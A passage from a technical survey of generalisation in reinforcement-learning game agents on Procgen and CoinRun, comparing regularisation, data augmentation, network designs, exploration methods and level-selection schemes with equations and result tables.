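The value function explanation is consistent with the sampling bound. Features that identify levels increase the mutual information between the policy and the training set, and keeping value errors from shaping the policy's features should reduce it. Nobody has a practical way to measure this mutual information in these agents, so researchers can't use the bound to determine how much of it comes from the value function.

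Training data that keeps changing as the agent learns could do harm even when levels are plentiful. This would lower the agent's score without creating a gap between training levels and new ones. Igl and colleagues found some support for this in two grid games with a new layout in every episode. Periodically replacing the network improved the score in a game where the agent crosses a series of rooms, especially in layouts with more rooms. It also helped agents learn much faster in a box-moving puzzle. But the harm can't be severe in every game, because IMPALA-CNN solved 98% of new CoinRun levels after training on an unlimited supply.

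The sampling bound doesn't apply to CoinRun levels with a moved coin, because those levels come from a different distribution than the training levels. The epistemic POMDP covers them in principle. An agent that allowed for both possible goals, the coin and the right-hand wall, would make a short detour to collect the coin on its way to the wall. PPO agents generally don't, because both goals led to the same behaviour on their training levels.

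## Trials of regularisation, data augmentation and network design

If agents overfit because they memorise too much about individual training levels, making this harder should help even without more levels. Researchers have tried many ways to do so while keeping the same learning algorithm, usually PPO. Some penalise or disturb the network during training, some alter the images, and others replace part of the network. Many raise scores on new levels, either by narrowing the generalisation gap or by making the agent better at the game overall.

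### Regularisers on CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tried several methods from supervised learning on CoinRun, using IMPALA-CNN and a fixed set of 500 levels. Ordinary agents solved about 99% of these levels and 80% of new ones, so any large improvement on new levels had to come from a smaller gap. The methods were:

- An L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. This favours small weights. Constants up to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ were tested, and $10^{-4}$ worked best.
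- Dropout, which sets a random share of the network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The best share was 10%.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread in the current batch of images. The same image therefore produces slightly different features in different batches.
- Data augmentation, which covered parts of each image with rectangles of random sizes and colours.
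- Added randomness in actions. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the other, PPO gave a larger reward for keeping the policy random.

All of these improved play on new levels. The two kinds of randomness helped most, and dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. The comparison isn't entirely even, because agents with dropout or extra randomness learned more slowly and trained for 512 million steps, while those with the L2 penalty trained for 256 million.

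The success of random actions is surprising, since sticky actions did little to prevent memorisation in Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues' grid mazes. In those mazes, one stray step rarely took an agent off its route. In CoinRun, one random action during a jump can land the character somewhere different, which may make memorised routes less reliable. Cobbe and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they expect the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

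Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and data augmentation worked only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because the methods address similar causes of overfitting. They also had little success combining extra randomness with the other methods, and could not explain why.

Dropout and an L2 penalty helped Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents most clearly when the agents trained further on the altered Atari games. The CoinRun agents had no such further training, so their results support claims about how well an agent plays a new level straight away, whereas the Atari results support claims about how quickly it can learn one.

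### Why altered images can mislead PPO

The simplest way to use data augmentation is to alter the images after the agent has played, then train on them as if the agent had seen the altered versions. RAD (Laskin and colleagues, 2020) does this. This approach works in supervised learning because a cropped picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows that it causes a problem in PPO.

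The problem lies in PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities. If $s$ is the original image and $f(s)$ the altered one, the correct ratio and the one RAD uses are

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Before the first update on a batch, the new and old policies are identical, so the correct ratio between their action probabilities is exactly 1. In RAD, the ratio can take almost any value because nothing forces the network to assign the same action probabilities to the original and augmented images.

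Suppose an agent has an 80% probability of jumping when it sees the original image, but would have a 40% probability if the image were recoloured. RAD's ratio then starts at 0.5. If the jump turned out badly, PPO should make it less likely. But PPO stops lowering an action's probability once the ratio is below 0.8, so it doesn't lower the jump's probability, even though the policy for the original image hasn't changed yet.

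Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator would make the ratio start at 1, but this is also incorrect. The agent chose its actions from the original images, so the probabilities in the ratio would no longer match how it collected its experience.

Raileanu and colleagues found that agents trained using RAD with greyscale images or random convolution (which distorts colours and textures) could do far worse in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot than agents trained with plain PPO.

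### The DrAC objective

Raileanu and colleagues' alternative, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), leaves the PPO objective untouched and calculates it only from original images. The altered images appear in two extra terms. The first measures how much the policy changes when the image does, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

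$$G_\pi = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}$$

The second is the squared difference between the values that the network predicts for the two images:

$$G_V = \left(V_\phi(s) - V_\phi(f(s))\right)^2$$

Both are zero if the alteration makes no difference to the network's output. DrAC then maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{DrAC}} = J_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

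where $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of the extra terms. Raileanu and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 and chose 0.1. The extra terms adjust only the network's response to the altered image, so its response to the original serves as the target. The policy and value function still share a network, unlike in IDAAC, a later method by Raileanu and Fergus.

DrAC depends on the assumption that the correct action and the value stay the same when the image changes. This is usually true of recolouring, but often not of flipping an image from left to right, because an agent that should go left in the original should go right in the mirror image.

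### Choosing an augmentation for each game

The best augmentation differs between games and is hard to predict by intuition. Raileanu and colleagues tried eight augmentations, and random cropping worked best in about half of the Procgen games. Random changes of colour worked best in Ninja, Climber and Miner, but random convolution worked best in Jumper, which looks a lot like Ninja.

UCB-DrAC chooses automatically during training. It treats the eight augmentations like slot machines with unknown payouts and uses the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule for deciding which machine to play next. Before update $t$, it picks the augmentation $f$ with the highest value of

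$$Q_t(f) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

$Q_t(f)$ is the agent's average return after the last ten updates that used $f$, and $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the rule has picked $f$. The second term is large for augmentations that have been tried only a few times, so the rule keeps testing them occasionally. The constant $c$, set to 0.1, controls how much it tests them. The average uses only recent returns because the agent keeps improving, and older returns would make an augmentation look worse than it is.

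In Dodgeball, the rule settled on cropping early in training. In Ninja, the augmentations had similar effects at first, and the rule took 15 million of the 25 million steps to settle on colour changes.

The rule uses only scores from the training levels. This makes its results more trustworthy than those for the best fixed augmentation, which Raileanu and colleagues picked for each game using scores on new levels. The rule's success is somewhat surprising, because training scores are often a poor guide to performance on new levels.

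### What augmentation achieved on Procgen

Raileanu and colleagues trained every method on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. They divided each score by PPO's score on the same game, averaged the results across games, and reported that UCB-DrAC did 19% better than PPO on training levels and 40% better on new ones. Agarwal and colleagues criticised this kind of averaging, and about half of the 40% comes from two games, BigFish and Dodgeball.

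Converting the published scores to Procgen's normalised returns gives a more balanced picture. (PPO's score on new Dodgeball levels appears as 11.7, but the published averages only work out if it was 1.7, so the conversion uses 1.7. The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

| Method | New levels, relative to PPO (%) | Normalised return, training | Normalised return, new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
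| PPO | 100 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 131 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 138 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| UCB-DrAC | 140 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

UCB-DrAC raised the normalised return on new levels by 0.10. About half of the gain came from better play on the training levels and half from a smaller gap between training and new levels. In Plunder, for example, its agents scored 11.1 on training levels against 6.0 for PPO. In Heist, they did no better than PPO on training levels but raised the score on new ones from 2.4 to 4.0, which is still close to the 3.5 that a blind agent gets. In CoinRun, the score on new levels was 8.5 with either method.

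RAD's improvement came mostly from a smaller gap between scores on training levels and new levels. DrAC's further advantage over RAD came entirely from better training scores, as its gap was slightly wider than RAD's. This makes sense if DrAC's extra terms help mainly by avoiding the biased update, which should hurt learning on all levels. However, the difference between the two methods on new levels is small, so the bias seems to do little damage when the augmentation is well chosen.

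Both extra terms contributed. Relative to PPO, agents scored 127% on new levels with only the policy term, 115% with only the value term and 138% with both. Choosing augmentations at random reduced UCB-DrAC's score from 140% to 103%, while cropping in every game gave 133%. Cropping therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and a researcher without the resources to tune anything could use cropping alone. Two methods in which another network learned to pick or create the augmentation reached only 105% and 101%.

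Raileanu and colleagues also tested whether augmentation made agents less sensitive to irrelevant backgrounds. They replaced the backgrounds in images from training levels with ones from other Procgen games, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical policies, to measure how much the policy changed. The divergence averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, so augmentation reduced the dependence on backgrounds but did not remove it.

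### Blending two images

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that cropping or recolouring one image at a time adds too little variety. Their method, mixreg, blends two images from the agent's recent play, which usually come from different levels:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

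The second equation blends the training signals in the same proportion, including the advantage and the target for the value function. Actions can't be blended, so the mixture takes the action from whichever image has the larger weight. The weight $\lambda$ is random and usually close to 0 or 1, so with the recommended settings, one image makes up more than 90% of the result in about two thirds of mixtures.

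Training on blends of two images is meant to make the network's output change gradually between images it has seen, instead of jumping unpredictably, even though no real level looks like a blend of two others. Blending the training signals as well was important. In some games, agents trained on blended images with unblended signals did no better than PPO.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500 hard levels for 200 million steps, with three runs per game. In the main comparison, they used six games with large generalisation gaps and left out Maze and Heist, where PPO did no better than random play. Mixreg clearly beat PPO on new levels and needed fewer training levels to reach the same score. It also helped with wider networks and with Rainbow, and adding an L2 penalty helped further in StarPilot.

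Cropping, coloured rectangles and random convolution did worse than mixreg and sometimes worse than PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that these local changes add little variety and make the training images less like the test images. The biased PPO update that Raileanu and colleagues describe could also partly explain the poor results, because these agents trained directly on altered images.

The published RAD code for Procgen also had a fault. Its cropping function cut a 64 by 64 pixel window out of an image that was already 64 by 64, so it changed nothing. Wang and colleagues enlarged the images to 75 by 75 before cropping them, and Raileanu and colleagues added a 12-pixel border. Scores for "RAD with cropping" on Procgen therefore show the effect of cropping only if the researchers corrected this fault.

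In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison on easy levels, mixreg reached 104% of PPO's score on training levels and 115% on new ones, so most of its benefit on new levels came from narrowing the gap between the two. Cropping in DrAC had a much larger benefit. The two studies had conflicting results on which approach is better, but they also differed in level difficulty, training time and how they used augmented images.

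### Random filters and limits on information

Two other methods did worse in the same comparison. Lee and colleagues (2019) pass each image through a convolutional layer with random weights, which are redrawn repeatedly during training. This changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes, so the network has to rely on shapes. IBAC-SNI, an earlier method by Igl and colleagues, adds noise at one layer of the network to limit how much information about the image can pass through. It leaves the noise out when the agent collects experience, so that the noise doesn't make the agent play worse.

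The random layer achieved 88% of PPO's score on training levels and 78% on new ones. But in CoinRun it raised the score on new levels from 8.5 to 9.3. Raileanu and colleagues used the settings that had worked best in CoinRun for both methods, so a lack of tuning may partly explain the poor results elsewhere.

IBAC-SNI averaged 103% on both training and new levels, but without the game Heist its average on new levels falls to about 83%. It scored 9.8 on new Heist levels, against 2.4 for PPO. That score is hard to believe because the same agents scored only 4.8 on their training levels, which come from the same generator. They would have had to solve 98% of unfamiliar levels but only 48% of familiar ones. In Leaper, both methods also scored higher on new levels than on training levels. These results are too doubtful to show whether limiting information helps.

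### Wider networks

Changing the network can help as much as changing the images. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN needed far fewer levels than Nature-CNN to close the generalisation gap. Cobbe and colleagues then enlarged IMPALA-CNN from three main blocks to five and doubled the channels per layer (a channel is the output of one filter). The larger network generalised better after training on 500 levels, but enlarging it further brought diminishing returns.

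For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by 1, 2 and 4. Each filter reads all the channels of the layer before it, so multiplying the channels by $k$ multiplies the number of weights by about $k^2$, or roughly 16 for the widest network. They also divided the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ and left the other settings unchanged.

After training on 500 levels, wider networks did better on new levels fairly consistently across games. This result, like those of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues in grid mazes, goes against the intuition that larger networks overfit more because they can memorise more. But wider networks also learned faster with unlimited levels, where memorising individual levels doesn't help. At least some of their advantage therefore comes from learning the games better, and not only from a smaller gap between performance on training levels and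 new ones.

### Average pooling

The last convolutional layer of IMPALA-CNN produces a small grid of features, 8 by 8 for an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The network flattens this grid into a list, and the next layer has separate weights for every feature at every position, so larger images require more weights. With four times the usual channels, that layer has about 2.1 million weights. Enlarging the image to 112 by 112 pixels makes the grid 14 by 14 and raises the number to 6.4 million.

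*Impoola* (2025) replaces the flattening with global average pooling, a common technique in image recognition. For each channel $c$, the network averages the feature $m_{ijc}$ over all positions in a grid of height $H$ and width $W$:

$$e_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} m_{ijc}$$

Each of the next layer's 256 units then needs only one weight per channel, or about 33,000 weights in total in the example above, whatever the image size. A feature also counts equally wherever it appears on the screen, so the network can't as easily tie an action to one exact arrangement of features.

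Averaging discards the position of each feature, but the last convolutional features can presumably encode how objects lie relative to one another before they are averaged. Each of these features can depend on an area up to 141 pixels across, which is larger than the whole image. Pooling does have a disadvantage in games where the view follows the character, such as CoinRun and Jumper. The character is always in the same place on the screen in these games, so separate weights for each position can help.

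### Sharper images

The standard Procgen image is so coarse that it can be hard to see which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. Trumpp and colleagues modified the games to show the same view at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. They trained PPO with IMPALA-CNN and with Impoola on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 games, using networks two, three and four times the standard width and five runs per game.

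Impoola's best result on new levels was an interquartile mean of 0.674, with the widest network and the sharpest images. IMPALA-CNN's best was 0.527, with the widest network and images of 80 by 80 pixels, and it got worse at higher resolutions. Impoola's best score was about 18% higher than its own score at the standard resolution with double width, which must have been about 0.57. So pooling already beat the best IMPALA-CNN without sharper images, and the larger part of the 28% difference came from making Impoola wider and its images sharper. (UCB-DrAC's 0.42 isn't comparable with these scores, because its network was narrower and the average included every game's result.)

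Most of this improvement came from a smaller gap between scores on training levels and new levels. Agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels at almost every resolution and width, so those scores had little room to improve. For the widest Impoola network, the gap shrank from about 0.30 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. An agent may be able to recognise a familiar level from a blurry image, but on a new level it has to make out what is there.

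The largest gains were in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where agents have to track small moving objects, and in Maze and Heist. CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper hardly benefited. With unlimited training levels, sharper images still helped Impoola but by less, so they improve play in general as well as transfer from a small training set. On the hard setting, both networks did better at 96 by 96 pixels than at 64 by 64. (The paper gives the number of hard training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.)

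IMPALA-CNN's trouble with high-resolution images seems to come from its oversized layer. It made better use of higher resolutions when Trumpp and colleagues added a fourth convolutional block, which halves the grid again, and it also improved when they reduced the number of units after the flattening. Another hint is that, on easy levels, the share of neurons that are almost never active rose with resolution in IMPALA-CNN and stayed lower in Impoola.

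They also examined which pixels most affected the policy in StarPilot. In Impoola, the share of pixels with little influence rose from about 72% at the standard resolution to 82% at the highest, and the influential pixels were mostly around the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. IMPALA-CNN showed no such change. These results are only suggestive because they come from one game and one saliency method. Training at 112 by 112 pixels also takes about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64.

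### Masked attention

In many games, the right action depends on a small part of the screen, so a network that ignores the rest should be less affected by changes there. Earlier methods used a separate network to select which pixels to hide. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this separate network takes the whole image as input, so it can also overfit and hide the wrong things on a new level.

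Their agent uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features, each labelled with its position. In each attention layer, every feature is updated with a weighted mix of the others. Horsch and colleagues add a switch for every pair of features $i$ and $j$, which turns on with probability

$$P(M_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\left(q_i \cdot k_j + \beta\right)$$

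where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the network calculates from the two features, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the switch is off, no information passes between the pair in that layer. In the first layer, each switch depends on only two features, so unfamiliar scenery elsewhere on the screen can't affect it.

Information can also take an indirect route through several layers. Horsch and colleagues therefore count every open path from the input to the output, $|A^{\mathrm{out}}|$, and divide by the largest possible number, $\mu$. An extra loss pushes this share towards a target $\alpha$, which they set to 5%:

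$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{|A^{\mathrm{out}}|}{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

They trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of ten Procgen games for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game, and tested them on 100 other levels. Converted to normalised returns and averaged over the ten games, their results are:

| Network | Training | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
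| Convolutional network | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Attention | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Attention with hidden pixels | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Sparse masked attention | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Sparse masking gave by far the best scores on new levels. Compared with ordinary attention, it widened the gap between training and new-level scores in eight of the ten games, and the whole improvement on new levels came from better training scores. In Chaser, for example, the score rose from 3.19 to 9.33 on training levels and from 2.71 to 8.73 on new ones. Ordinary attention had barely learned that game, so masking seems to have made the network easier to train. Compared with the convolutional network, sparse masking narrowed the gap in eight games, but about three quarters of the average improvement still came from better training scores.

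Horsch and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing unnecessary information, and some of their evidence fits this explanation. In Dodgeball, where an agent mostly needs to watch its surroundings, every degree of masking they tried improved scores on new levels. In Maze, where the route depends on the whole screen, masking helped much less. But because training scores also rose so much, these results don't show that the agents overfitted less. All the networks used the same PPO settings, and Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning each network separately could make the others more competitive.

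Even the best of these agents generalised very little in Maze. They averaged 9.77 out of 10 on their training mazes and 5.41 on new ones, while an agent that can't see the screen gets about 5.

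## Trials of new learning algorithms and of choosing training levels

The trials of wider networks, sharper images and masked attention all used ordinary PPO. Other researchers have changed the learning algorithm, how agents explore, or which levels they train on. Several of these changes improve play on new levels more than data augmentation does. One also works in Maze and Heist, where most methods do little better than an agent that can't see the screen.

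### Training in alternating phases

Giving the policy and the value function separate networks keeps value errors out of the policy's features, but it makes PPO much worse on Procgen, and in many games the agent shows no sign of progress. The policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, so without the steadier signal from the value function, the policy network struggles to learn useful features from images.

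Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, proposed a compromise, known as PPG, that alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent plays and updates its policy network with PPO's objective, while a separate network learns the value function. This happens 32 times, and the program stores all the images along with the returns that the value function should have predicted.
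2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra output of the policy network learns to predict those stored returns, while a penalty discourages changes to the policy.

For an image $s$ with stored return $\hat{V}$, the policy network minimises the following in the auxiliary phase:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_\theta(s) - \hat{V}\right)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\right]$$

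$V_\theta$ is the extra output, and the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy before the phase and the current policy. The agent never uses $V_\theta$ to play. This output serves only to give the policy network features that help predict returns.

Separating the phases also lets the policy and the value function train for different numbers of passes over the same data. One pass over each batch was nearly always enough for the policy, but the value function benefited from several. PPO works best with three passes, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the extra two help only because they train the value function.

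PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game, but this experiment did not use held-out levels. Raileanu and Fergus later tested PPG on held-out levels, alongside two algorithms of their own.

### Predicting advantages and hiding the time

PPG still trains the policy network to predict values, which can push it to identify individual levels. The first of Raileanu and Fergus's algorithms, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), never does. A separate value network predicts the return, and the program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action the agent took. The policy network then maximises

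$$J_{\mathrm{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a\left(A_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \hat{A}_t\right)^2$$

averaged over the batch. $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ rewards randomness, and the last term penalises errors in the policy network's own predictions of the advantage, $A_\theta$. These predictions take over the value function's role of helping the network learn features. Simply adding them to PPO's shared network worked less well, which suggests that value errors do some harm even when the network also predicts advantages.

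IDAAC, the second algorithm, adds a small network called a discriminator. It receives the policy network's features for two images from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first image came earlier. The policy network has to minimise

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

This is smallest when $D = \tfrac{1}{2}$, meaning the discriminator gives equal probability to either image having come first. The features should then contain little information about how far the episode has run, which an agent could otherwise use to recall how many steps remain in a familiar level.

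Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 easy levels of all 16 games for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. Converted to normalised returns, their results are as follows (gaps calculated before rounding):

| Method | New levels, relative to PPO (%) | Normalised return, training | Normalised return, new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| PPG | 152 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
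| DAAC | 162 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| IDAAC | 164 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

PPG had by far the best training scores, which contradicts the statement in the paper's text that DAAC and IDAAC beat every other method on training levels too. The gap between PPG's scores on training levels and new levels was wider than PPO's, as one would expect if value features encourage overfitting. But PPG also scored much higher than PPO on new levels, so any harm from those features was smaller than the benefit of learning the games better.

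IDAAC's narrow gap between training and new levels is less impressive than it looks. About four fifths of the reduction relative to PPO comes from Maze and Heist, where IDAAC did much worse than PPO on the training levels. In Maze, for example, IDAAC scored 6.4 on training levels against PPO's 9.1, while the two scored about the same on new levels (5.6 and 5.5). IDAAC's largest gains over PPO on new levels were in BigFish (18.5 against 3.7) and Plunder (23.3 against 5.2), and its gains on training levels in those games were almost as large. IDAAC is clearly a better algorithm than PPO on Procgen, but most of its advantage seems to come from learning the games better rather than from overfitting less.

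The discriminator added little, since IDAAC's average was only 1.4 percentage points above DAAC's, with a standard deviation of about 6 for each. All these agents used a discount factor of 0.999, so the incentive to identify levels by their length may have been weak in many of the games.

### Exploring more widely in training

An agent may also fail on a new level because it ends up in situations it rarely visited in training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates this with a 5 by 5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in the same corner and has to reach a neighbouring one. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent keeps its value estimates in a table with an entry for every square and action, so it has no images to misinterpret.

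One experiment compared two agents that explored differently. One sometimes acted at random, as DQN does, and the other favoured actions it had tried less often. Both quickly found the best route from the corner where they started in training. From a new corner, the agent that explored at random did much worse on average over 100 runs, and its results varied widely between runs, while the other agent reliably found the best route.

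The example shows that exploration can prepare an agent for places off its usual route. However, the new starting square was part of the grid the agent trained on, whereas a new Procgen level contains arrangements it could not have visited during training. Jiang and colleagues argue that the two cases are similar because an agent that makes a mistake on a new level often lands in a position that a good player would have avoided, and must then know how to recover.

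Their algorithm, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), builds on QR-DQN. It has $M$ output layers, and each one predicts $N$ quantiles of the return from every action. If $\theta_{ij}(s,a)$ is output layer $i$'s prediction of quantile $j$ and $\bar{\theta}_j$ is the average over output layers, the agent's uncertainty is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\mathrm{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij}(s,a) - \bar{\theta}_j(s,a)\right)^2$$

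The estimated epistemic uncertainty, $\hat{\sigma}_{\mathrm{epi}}(s,a)$, is large when the output layers disagree, which generally happens where the agent has little experience. In training, the agent takes the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\hat{\sigma}_{\mathrm{epi}}(s,a)$. It plays several copies of the game in parallel, each with a different $\varphi$, so it continues to explore in some copies after it has settled on a good policy in others.

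The formula excludes the spread of the quantiles by design. Two levels can begin with equivalent images but lead to different returns, so the predicted returns stay spread out however often the agent plays them. An agent that sought out every kind of uncertainty would keep revisiting such situations without learning anything new. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, two methods that didn't separate the kinds of uncertainty scored below plain DQN on Procgen, although both do well on Atari.

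In tests with five runs per game, each trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, EDE's interquartile mean on new levels was more than twice QR-DQN's and higher than IDAAC's. The ordinary means of EDE and IDAAC were about equal. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish, so its results in the other games don't depend on game-specific tuning.

The comparison covers only new levels, so EDE's advantage may come partly from learning the training levels better. Results from the survival game Crafter make this plausible. Rainbow scored 4.3% there with its usual exploration and 11.7% with EDE's. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so this improvement comes from more effective learning rather than from closing a gap between familiar and new levels.

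### Exploring when unsure on a new level

Data augmentation and IDAAC both try to remove details that don't affect the right action. In Maze this can't be enough, because the right action depends on the layout of each maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* by hiding the walls and the goal from an agent with memory and training it on 128 mazes. It still solved 85% of those mazes, presumably by working out from its own movements which maze it was in. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

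They then trained agents to explore instead of reaching the goal. The agent's reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \log\left\lVert x_t - x_t^{(k)} \right\rVert$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and $x_t^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest match among the earlier images in the episode. The agent earns more by reaching places that look different from where it has already been. It also learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode.

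After training on 200 levels, these agents had much smaller generalisation gaps than agents trained on the game's normal reward:

| Game | Gap when exploring (%) | Gap with the normal reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

The agents' training scores were close to those of hand-written rules, such as always following the wall in Maze, which suggests that the small gap between training and test scores did not come from exploring badly everywhere. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because it is more varied than a route to a goal. Unlike the other agents, the exploring agents had a memory, but adding one to the other agents made them worse.

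The ExpGen algorithm combines an exploring policy with a group of agents trained separately on the normal reward. On a new level, if the agents choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. If they disagree, the exploring policy moves the character somewhere new, where the agents may agree again.

With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. In Raileanu and Fergus's runs, PPO solved about 55% in Maze and 25% in Heist, and IDAAC solved about 56% and 35%. The best earlier result in Maze was 66%, from LEEP, an algorithm developed by the researchers who proposed the epistemic POMDP. LEEP also trains a group of agents, but when they disagree, it in effect chooses at random between their actions.

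These results support the idea that agents fail partly because they don't know how to act when unsure. ExpGen's agents had no more training levels than PPO's, and the improvement over LEEP suggests that purposeful exploration works better than random choice. The method takes more computation than a single PPO agent because it requires training several agents and an exploring policy. It suits games like Maze, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time. Exploring is riskier in a game where one wrong move is fatal, although the exploring policy learns to avoid death because dying ends the episode. Besides Maze and Heist, ExpGen did especially well in Jumper. For the best results across all 16 games, Zisselman and colleagues combined it with IDAAC.

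### Choosing which levels to practise

Agents usually practise on training levels drawn at random, including ones they have already mastered and ones that are still far too hard. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, chooses levels by how much the agent seems likely to learn from them. Unlike Justesen and colleagues' rising-difficulty scheme, it doesn't need a generator with a difficulty setting. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, give the probability of replaying level $l$ as

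$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l) + \rho\,P_C(l)$$

$P_S$ favours levels with a high learning score, and $P_C$ favours those the agent hasn't played for a long time. The score depends on the errors in the value function's predictions,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

because a level that keeps surprising the agent probably has more to teach it. The program updates a level's score only when the agent plays that level, so an old score may no longer be accurate. $P_C$ ensures that the agent occasionally returns to neglected levels. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.1 and $P_S$ for a mastered level has dropped to zero, the agent still chooses that level with a tenth of the probability $P_C$ gives it, and this grows the longer the level goes unplayed.

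In Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, PLR reached 128% of PPO's score on new levels, and a normalised return of 0.41 against PPO's 0.31. It raised the score in BigFish from 3.7 to 10.9 and in Chaser from 3.5 to 6.9, but made no difference in Maze. PLR's effect on the generalisation gap is unclear because its published training scores conflict. They are 107% of PPO's in the summary, but the scores for individual games average about 71%. In StarPilot, PLR is listed as scoring 2.6 on training levels and 27.9 on new ones. The conflict may arise because the scores for individual games come from practice episodes, in which PLR chose difficult levels.

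PLR's benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. In experiments with PPG on ten Procgen games, *Syllabus* (2024) found that PLR did worse than choosing levels at random when the value function was trained for one pass over each batch, and no better when it was trained for three. The researchers suspect that PLR picks the wrong levels if the value function is inaccurate. The improvements from PLR and PPG therefore can't just be added together.

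### Imagined levels and recorded play

Güzel and colleagues applied PLR to levels that a neural network generates. They first recorded a million steps per game of expert, mediocre and random agents playing 200 training levels. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learned to predict the next image from the last four images and actions. Other networks learned to predict rewards and when an episode ends. A new agent then practised entirely inside this simulation, in episodes of 5 to 22 steps that each began from a recorded image.

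Half of the imagined episodes started from a random image and had a random length. In the other half, PLR chose a starting image and length that the agent had tried before. The researchers call the whole method IMAC. They compared it with agents that learned directly from the recordings, and tested all of them on new levels of the real games with three runs each:

| Game | Behavioural cloning | Best of CQL, IQL and BCQ | Simulation, random choice | IMAC |
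|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.35 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.98 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 2.21 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 0.50 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

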